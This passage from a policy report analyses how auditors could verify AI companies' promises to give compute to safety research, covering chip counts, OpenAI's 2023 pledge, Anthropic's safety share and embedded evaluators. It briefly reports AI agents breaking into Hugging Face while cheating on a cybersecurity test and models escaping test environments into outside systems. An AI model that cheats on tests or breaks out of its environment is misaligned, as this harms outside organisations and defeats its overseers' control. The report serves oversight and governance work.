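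The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff at Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not confirm this and put nothing in writing. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, Nvidia already offers customers an optional location monitoring service.

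Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Even a scheduled visit could find smuggled servers missing, since they are unlikely to be returned for an inspection. But advance notice gives a smuggler time to put something in their place, so the objection is sound if inspectors only count boxes.

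In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to encourage tips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their tips. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and members of a pool could set the same deadline for their own auditor.

### Counting the pool's chips

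At the rate Aarne and Grunewald propose, the 10,000-chip example pool would receive an average of 0.7 random visits a month, costing about $25,000 a year. The earlier formula for random visits gives a chance of at least one visit of about 50% within a month and 98% within six months. The pool could easily afford more visits.

Suppose the pool has 1,250 servers with eight chips each, and a member moves 25 servers (200 chips) to its own data centre and leaves replicas in their place. An auditor who counted the servers would still get 1,250. If the auditor tested whether ten randomly chosen servers worked, the chance of including a replica would be only 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to test 142 servers, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use. Testing could be as simple as requesting a signed reply from each chip, which software could do for all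 10,000 at once on a running cluster.

Timed replies would be less useful for showing that the chips had not moved. They can help to show that a chip is not in China, but a member of the pool might move chips only across a city. An extra 20 km of cable would add about 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could hide. Cameras and seals on the server racks would be better suited to detecting such a move.

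Even a perfect count shows only that 10,000 working chips are present. Inspectors need the checks described in the previous section to learn what the chips computed, and the count doesn't show how many other chips a member owns. Suppose a developer promises the pool 5% of its chips, declares that it has 60,000 and sets aside 3,000. If it actually has 100,000, it owes the pool 5,000, but an inspector at the declared sites would find nothing wrong.

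In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) survey ways for governments to find undeclared data centres. Large sites can be detected by satellite from their heat, or through unusual electricity use. Customs and financial records can reveal large purchases, and insiders can report hidden activity. Wasil and colleagues warn that no single method is foolproof.

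A pool of companies could more simply ask the chip suppliers for their sales records. If a supplier's records showed 100,000 chips sold to a developer that had declared 60,000, the auditor could ask about the other 40,000, as in the Megaspeed case. The members would have to authorise suppliers to release these figures to the auditor. Sales records would still miss chips that the developer rented from a cloud provider or bought through another company, so the agreement would have to define which of those count.

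The members could avoid most of this work by promising a fixed number of chip-hours instead of a percentage. The auditor would then need to check only the chips that supplied those hours. But the fixed amount would become a smaller share of the members' compute as they bought more chips, so they would have to renegotiate it every year or two.

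## Compute set aside for safety research

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in 2023. It promised a percentage of its compute rather than a fixed number of chip-hours, and because it made the promise alone, no rival had a right to check it. The dispute over whether OpenAI kept the promise shows what a pool agreement would have to define before an auditor could judge compliance.

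### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) states that the company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem, over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. OpenAI had dissolved the team a few days earlier and told Bloomberg that it was integrating the work into its wider research.

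Fortune relied on anonymous sources, and there is no known public record of the team's chip-hours to check their claims against. But even an auditor with the complete job log might have struggled to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because the promise was open to several readings.

Suppose the company had 50,000 chips in July 2023 and averaged 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 over the next four years. These invented numbers show how much the readings differ.

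| Reading of the promise | Chip-hours owed over four years |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, running for all four years | 350 million |
| A fifth of what the 2023 chips can do in one year, spread over four years | 88 million |
| A fifth of whatever the company has at the time | 1,489 million |

The largest amount is 17 times the smallest. The words "to date" seem to rule out the last reading, although some people probably understood the promise that way. On the first reading, the company must give safety research the time of 10,000 chips. That is 20% of its stock at the start and 2% once the stock has grown tenfold. The company could therefore keep its promise while safety research shrank to a small part of its work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that its share had been smaller a year earlier. A promise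 tied to the 2023 stock therefore covers a smaller share of the company's compute each year.

The promise also set no delivery schedule within the four years. In the example, the company could deliver all 350 million chip-hours in the fourth year, when they would take up only 8% of its capacity. The actual four-year period ends in July 2027, so an auditor who found the team short of chips in May 2024 could have reported the shortage but could not have proved a breach.

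Members could settle the timing by setting monthly or quarterly amounts of compute. Those who preferred a percentage would also have to agree on what it is a percentage of.

### What Anthropic's 6% measures

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the sample week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The company produced the estimate itself, but it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

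According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the work Anthropic counted as safety included alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend; interpretability, which studies how a model works internally; and evaluations, which test what a model can and will do. Many of these projects also make a model more capable. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and therefore called its estimate conservative.

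The more compute a developer spends on work that serves both safety and capability, the more its reported safety share depends on how it counts that work. Suppose 6% of a developer's research compute goes mainly to safety, 10% serves both purposes equally and 84% goes mainly to capability. The developer could report a safety share of 6%, 11% or 16%, depending on whether it counted none, half or all of the mixed work. Each figure would be accurate under its own counting rule, so an auditor could confirm any of them.

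The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on the denominator. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Six percent of that amount would be about $356 million, or 4% of the total bill. This conversion is rough because it applies one week's share to six months and treats the entire $5.93 billion as research compute.

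Press accounts disagree about a second figure, 12%:

- The Indian Express, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI itself carries out.
- Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.
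- EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used, whatever its purpose.

The first reading is probably right. Three accounts agree on it, and Bloomberg's range fits it, although monitoring is only one kind of safety work. Only EconoTimes gives a different reading, and it published five weeks after the others. If the first reading is correct, 12% applies to one part of Anthropic's research, and 6% remains the figure for all of it.

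Neither percentage measures how hard a company works on safety. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. A team of fifty people studying a small model might use fewer chips than one engineer training a large one. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company could meet that target while using far less than a third of its compute for safety.

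The share can also rise without any increase in safety work. If a developer uses 6,000 chips for safety and 94,000 for capability research, its safety share is 6%. If it then postpones a training run that needs 40,000 chips and leaves those chips idle or gives them to customers, the share rises to 10% (6,000 ÷ 60,000). Anthropic, for example, delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). An auditor should therefore report chip-hours as well as percentages, and cover more than one week.

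### Displacement within one company's chips

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic released its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted by Gan, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

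If other developers work the same way, no particular chips are set aside for safety research. A developer might use a chip to test a model for dangerous behaviour at noon and to write code for a customer an hour later. So an auditor can only count the hours that the company's records assign to safety.

This also makes displacement easy. Suppose a developer uses 2,400 chips for its own safety research and then promises a pool time on another 3,000. It could meet the promise largely by moving its existing projects into the pool.

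| What happens to the developer's own safety research | Chips on pool work | Chips on own safety work | Chips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues unchanged | 3,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| The developer halves it | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| The developer moves all of it into the pool | 3,000 | 0 | 600 |

The pool's logs would be the same in every row. As with displaced money, the result also depends on the baseline. If the developer would have doubled its own safety research anyway, to 4,800 chips, the last row becomes a loss of 1,800 chips.

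An auditor can track compute in more detail than money, because job logs record who ran what at every hour, while a safety budget is usually an annual figure. If the same researchers ran the same code under the company's own account in May and under the pool's account in June, the auditor could see the move, but only with logs from the developer's whole fleet, including those from before the pool began. The baseline period should end before negotiations start, since a developer that expected to be measured would have a reason to run less safety work during them.

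The members would also need a common unit for measuring compute. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware, and an old chip does much less work in an hour than a new one. If an agreement counted all chip-hours equally, a member could contribute its slowest chips and keep the fast ones. Converting everything into H100-hours would help, but different chips suit different jobs, so any conversion rate would favour some members.

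Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how tempting diversion might be. The company says in its filing that customers want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, which is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. Diverting 1% of the example pool's monthly compute would take 72,000 chip-hours, worth $144,000 at $2 a chip-hour. If that compute served customers, it would bring in almost $1 million at Anthropic's average rate. The next customer may pay less than the average one, but a member short of chips could still gain several times what the diverted hours cost.

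However, chips are not perfectly interchangeable. Gan notes that Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A cluster built for training may work poorly for serving customers, which would limit how quickly a member could switch pooled chips to its most profitable use.

### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

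One way to avoid arguing about labels would be to make the results public. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, made this suggestion in August 2026 as part of a plan to slow the development of the most capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require each leading developer to divide its compute roughly as follows:

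| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | At least 70% |
| Safety research that the developer publishes, or compute it donates to safety charities | At least 25% |
| Anything else, including capability research | The remaining 5% |

This law would apply to individual companies, not a pool of rivals, but the 25% resembles the share that members would promise to a pool while keeping their own chips. Auditors with employee-level access would check the shares.

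The group doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their projects than an outsider does and the group expects most research to mix the two. It proposes that auditors enforce publication instead. If a company used its safety allocation to make models more capable, it would pay for all of the compute, and every competitor would get the results. A company would then have little reason to mislabel such work. Publication would also expose flagrant violations, since rivals have the skill and motive to recognise a commercial project presented as safety research.

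The argument is good but incomplete, because the company has to spend the 25% on something. Suppose it can use a block of this compute for a safety project worth $1 million to it, or for a capability project worth $10 million if the results stay secret and $2 million if they are published. Publication reduces the gain from mislabelling from $9 million to $1 million, but the company would still prefer the capability project unless helping its rivals cost it more than $1 million. For example, a technique that makes models cheaper to run could be worth developing this way even if every developer can then use it.

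Auditors would still have three jobs if companies had to publish the research. They would check that the company spent the full 25%, which requires the same accounting of chip-hours as any other rule. They would compare the job log with the published results to make sure that nothing is missing. They would also rule on exceptions, since the proposal would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Auditors would have to make sure that any progress on capability was still published, which requires recognising it, so they would have to do some of the classification that publication was meant to avoid.

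The AI Futures Project concedes that its rule could make safety research less useful. A company that must publish its experiments may avoid running them on its newest models and methods, because the details would leak. Researchers would then study systems unlike the ones that pose the risk. Requiring companies to publish more makes the rule easier to enforce but may make the research less relevant. The group is unsure how to balance the two and suggests starting with a requirement of about 5%. That is low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability. The requirement would rise to 25% if the early results were good.

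A 5% requirement might also change very little. By the rough conversion above, Anthropic already uses about 4% of its compute for safety, so it could meet most of the requirement by publishing work it had already planned. Publication discourages developers from labelling other work as safety research, but it doesn't stop them from counting the required compute in place of safety compute they would have used anyway.

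The group considers one alternative competitive with publishing the results. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. The government would then adjust the required share of compute based on this estimate. This would keep the results private, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication is meant to make unnecessary.

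A pool may not need to publish all its results. Sharing them among the members would remove most of a member's private advantage over the others, though not over developers outside the pool. It would also reveal less to the public and foreign competitors than publication would. The members would need legal advice first, because exchanging technical plans with rivals might violate antitrust law.

### Drawing the line after all

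By November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project were emphasizing classification more. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Governments or the companies could add limits later. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on chips that nobody monitors.

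*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also proposes a cap on capability research. In its illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. After the change, customers receive most of the rest. To enforce such a cap, somebody has to decide which research counts as capability research.

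In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) offer a definition intended to meet three conditions: limiting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, companies should not be able to escape it by redescribing their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three, but would leave the company no room to do more safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities, while accepting that no definition can track exactly which work will improve capability.

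When in doubt, they would count a project as capability work, because they consider it much worse to exempt work that speeds up AI than to restrict work that doesn't. Anthropic's treatment of evenly mixed projects also leans towards counting them as capability work. An equivalent rule for a pool would exclude doubtful work from a member's contribution. This would stop members from filling their quota with product research, but it would also discourage useful projects that serve both purposes.

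Westover and Sheffield also regard projects that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense when the goal is to slow a whole company, whose progress depends on large training runs. Members of a pool might be less willing to ignore small projects, since one member could learn something commercially valuable from a small experiment. Safety projects that need few chips would also barely count in such a system, however important they were.

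Under the proposed audits, companies would log every workload with its chip-hours, user, model and data. In the full version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, though this figure does not come from testing such a system.

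If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it is too large a gap for auditing a pool. A developer with 500,000 chips could leave the equivalent of 30,000 unaccounted for, three times the size of the example pool. The gap would also exceed the roughly 4% of compute that Anthropic seems to use for safety. An audit precise enough to detect a cut in capability research from 64% to 19% may still not show whether the company did any safety research.

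### Sorting a month of jobs

The records are not always enough. Suppose a member owes the pool the use of 2,500 chips for a 30-day month, or 1.8 million chip-hours. Its log lists five projects, and re-execution and power readings have confirmed that each ran as declared.

| Project | Chip-hours | Does it count as safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour | 500,000 | Yes |
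| Studying how a model works internally | 300,000 | Yes |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | 300,000 | Probably, though any product needs this too |
| Training a model to make fewer mistakes | 400,000 | Disputed |
| Training a stronger model to monitor other models | 300,000 | Disputed |

The total is exactly 1.8 million chip-hours, so an auditor who accepted every project would find that the member had met its obligation. An auditor who rejected the two disputed projects would credit it with 1.1 million, or 61%. The two would differ by 700,000 chip-hours even though they accepted the same records. A 1% diversion from this member's contribution, which the technical checks are meant to find, would be 18,000 chip-hours, so the choice of definition could matter about 39 times as much.

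Better records would narrow the disagreement somewhat. Before each large project, the member could file a short research plan stating what it hoped to learn and how it would use the results. The auditor could later check whether the experiments matched the plan. For example, the auditor would find a mismatch if the member had planned to test whether a monitoring model catches deception, but its researchers measured only how well the model wrote code.

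How a project's results are used is weaker evidence of diversion, because people want safety research to end up in products. If a technique makes a model less likely to deceive its users, its developer ought to use it. An auditor who traces a model from a safety project into a product might suspect that the project was commercial from the start. To decide, the auditor would have to judge how much of the project's value lay in the safer behaviour and how much in the better product, and two honest auditors could disagree.

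Before the pool opens, the members could measure how much experts disagree about what counts as safety research. Several experts would separately sort the same 200 past projects using the draft definition, and the members would compare the answers. The comparison should weight projects by chip-hours, because the agreement is about compute. If two experts agreed on 199 projects but disagreed on one that used 30% of the compute, they would have agreed on 99.5% of the projects but only 70% of the compute. The members could then write a specific rule for that kind of project before any of them is accused of diverting compute.

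### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Even accurate labels may not give the members what they want. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled an AI developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator chooses the split that minimises the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and can delay each advance by at most 12 months.

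Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the division, and that the developer has no aims of its own. This amounts to assuming a perfect audit. For that assumption to hold in practice, an auditor would have to measure all three shares, because measuring the safety share alone would not show where the extra compute came from.

In the model, taking compute for safety research from customers leaves capability research on schedule. If the developer instead halves the share that goes to capability research, it reaches the final level of capability about four months later. This gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers when capability research uses more than about 64% of the developer's compute. He compares this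 with Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from capability research.

That conclusion also depends on how compute is labeled. The 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research. Tom's Hardware's lower estimate of 66% excludes free users, and removing 6% of that for safety leaves about 62%, just under Gan's dividing line. The true share may be higher, because the 66% is a minimum. An auditor would need a rule for each of these categories to decide which side of the line a company was on.

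Under Gan's main assumptions, a developer should do relatively more of its safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. An audit that checked only an annual or four-year total would not detect that a developer had left this work until the end of the period, which a loose reading of OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have allowed.

Gan's formulas also show how a false label can do harm twice. In one of his cases, safety research receives 14.77% of compute and capability research 50%. Suppose about a third of the supposed safety work, 4.77 points, is really capability research. Safety learning depends on the safety share s, compared with 5% at the start:

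learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

With 14.77% of the compute, safety researchers would learn at 1.36 times the starting rate. With the true share of 10%, they learn at 1.21 times that rate, or about 11% more slowly. Capability research has 54.77% of the compute instead of 50%. In the model, its speed also grows with the square root of its compute, so it runs about 4.7% faster at any given level of capability, which leaves safety researchers less time to learn.

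A perfect audit would correct those labels but would not remove spillover, the capability progress that comes from genuine safety research. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases he tries, the loss is small unless safety research also advances capability. Spillover matters more than the other uncertainties because it changes what each division of compute costs, and so which divisions the regulator can afford.

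For its own projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that publishing safety research done with 25% of a company's compute would advance capability as much as giving capability research another 5%. Its plan leaves only 5% for capability research directly, so this spillover would double the effective amount. If the spillover were twice as large, the effective amount would be 15%, three times the direct allocation. Both cases could occur even if the logs accurately recorded what every chip was doing.

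Gan took his main risk assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. He also assumed that compute is initially split 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. On these assumptions, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan does not present these figures as estimates of the real risk.

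An auditor might be able to measure some spillover. If a safety project produced a new training technique, the auditor could train two small models on trusted machines, one with the technique and one without, and compare their abilities. This would take compute, and a result for small models may not hold for large ones. It would also work only for techniques that someone can isolate and test. If a safety project gave researchers a better understanding of why their models fail, they could use it in their next product, and the auditor would have nothing to compare.

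## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor trying to distinguish safety research from product work has to read research plans, see job logs and question engineers, mostly inside the company. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators study AI models rather than pooled chips or money, but the terms of their access are the best public evidence of how much scrutiny a leading developer will accept.

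### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The agreements followed security incidents at both companies that summer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

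| Evaluator | Company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards, and assess whether models behave as intended |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards |
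| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by studying the inside of models |

Anthropic was the first to name an evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch a model develop in training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and inform the public. But Anthropic adds that many details are undecided, and that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in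 this kind of work over five years.

OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's terms are narrower and more specific than Anthropic's, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in the most detail. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gets six weeks on site from early December. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers compute costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of past training.

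OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. The full version of the report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

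Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the agreement limits them to certain claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering. Apollo will publish two reports. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that the evaluator can explain its own limits publicly.

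METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, can set its own priorities within one training run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not agreed on its scope. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

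These publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published results. Under the November terms, Transluce and Apollo can at least say what OpenAI kept from them. Similar terms would be very useful to members of a pool, who would learn which questions a rival had refused to answer without seeing the rival's secrets.

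An audit's scope can also shrink once the work begins. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. Similarly, an auditor who expected access to a member's whole compute fleet could receive the logs of only one cluster.

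The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology chiefs signed on 29 September 2026, adds a more general promise of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, investigate and publish. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

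### Compute, money and advance notice

None of the five tasks includes checking how a company divides its compute or spends its money. A METR evaluator who samples records from OpenAI's largest training run might learn how many chips the run used, but would have no reason to ask how OpenAI used its other chips. thezvi also objects that none of the four OpenAI projects involves checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

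Anthropic describes the role more broadly. It says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, which could include a promise to contribute chip-hours to a pool. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as the share of its research compute that goes to safety. That would be the closest yet to an audit of compute allocation at a leading developer. But the tasks Anthropic has announced for Accenture all concern models and safeguards.

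Each OpenAI agreement begins with an agreed scope, and an evaluator must ask to look at anything outside it, so the company learns in advance what the evaluator wants to see. This may do little harm when the evaluator is examining a finished training run, provided nobody can edit the records. It would matter much more for undeclared compute use, because a member could stop the job while considering the request.

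Giving evaluators access like an employee's would solve part of this problem. An evaluator who could open the job scheduler at any hour, as many engineers can, would not need to announce a visit. The company could still record what the evaluator opened, but it would not know beforehand. A pool agreement could give its auditor this standing access to the scheduler and power readings, but not to the code or models.

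Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A pool's auditor could handle a long job log by sampling it, but only because the question is narrow, and random sampling can't answer an open question such as whether a company is safe.

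### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit of an AI company. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole company.

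| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all leading AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, fewer company statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
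| AAL-3 | Broader evidence, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the organisations OpenAI later chose. The paper appeared ten months before the OpenAI agreements, so placing them on its scale is a matter of judgement. Transluce sees more confidential material than an AAL-1 audit would normally involve, but it examines one set of tests at one company, using documents the company selects, so it lacks the company-wide view that AAL-2 involves. Accenture's work would come closer to AAL-2 if Anthropic gave the access it describes.

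An audit would need to be at AAL-4 to catch a member who is hiding a diversion. At every lower level, the auditor has to assume that some of what the company provides is genuine, and that assumption would be wrong if the member diverted chips and falsified the log. An AAL-2 audit might still catch a careless member, or one whose engineers kept accurate notes, but it could not establish that no diversion took place.

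AAL-4 may be easier to reach for a pool than for a whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rule out deception about everything that affects a company's safety, while a pool's auditor has to rule it out only for the pooled resources. If an outside firm runs a shared cluster, the logs come from that firm rather than from the member under audit. If the members pay into a joint fund, the bank can send its statements straight to the auditor. But if each member keeps its own chips, AAL-4 is as hard to reach as it is for a whole company, because the auditor depends on the member's machines, administrators and records for nearly everything.

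Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to compute allocation and staff interviews, among other things, with more access for higher levels of assurance. The audits they propose cover four kinds of risk: misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction. They don't cover broken promises to other developers, but an auditor who already had a company's compute records could, with little extra work, check whether it was keeping its commitment to a pool, if the company agreed.

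They also warn that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, so every finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. In a pool, a finding about whether chips had been removed might last for months if seals and cameras protected them. A finding about undeclared use would cover only the period the auditor measured, since a member could start diverting chips the next day.

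### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds.

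Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A harsh report on Anthropic's models could hurt that group's sales, even if Accenture's fee for the evaluation were fixed. The fee itself would not breach the letter's conditions, which allow a company to pay its evaluator as long as the amount does not depend on the findings.

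The letter's conditions are weaker than the test for an independent audit, which none of the three evaluators below would pass.

| Evaluator | Who chose it? | Who pays? | Who decides what it sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which describes access like an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives | OpenAI, by agreement with METR |
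| Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI supplies compute and equipment | OpenAI, request by request |

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still lack independence in the other two respects. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access, and OpenAI can decide how broad after reading the first report. There is no evidence that this has influenced Transluce, but its position is similar to that of the factory auditors in Gujarat, who needed the goodwill of the plants they checked.

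METR's critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. Whether or not they are right, the complaint would cause difficulty in a pool, because an auditor can be independent of the member it is inspecting and still be too close to another member. OpenAI, for example, might reasonably hesitate to show its job logs to an auditor it considered too close to Anthropic.

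Goodfire is in an even more awkward position. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting. That arrangement may suit a company that wants help with its training runs, but it would not suit one that needs to convince its rivals that it isn't diverting pooled compute or funding.

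Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that companies use standard terms so they cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait for a set period before moving between AI companies and auditors. Under their proposal, a separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. OpenAI's protocols for its own evaluators also have sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

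Anthropic says that funding for embedded evaluation should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources". A resource pool could pay its evaluators from shared funds from the start, since its members will have to set up a common budget anyway.

### Interviews when the company holds the records

Engineers may be the auditor's best source when the audited company controls the logs, because the company can change the description of a compute job in a minute but can't so easily change what a dozen people remember about it. Interviews are also among the few ways to learn a project's purpose, which determines whether its compute was mislabelled.

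How the auditor chooses the people matters a great deal. Suppose 200 employees work with the pooled chips and four of them know about a diversion. If the auditor picks 30 at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the four is:

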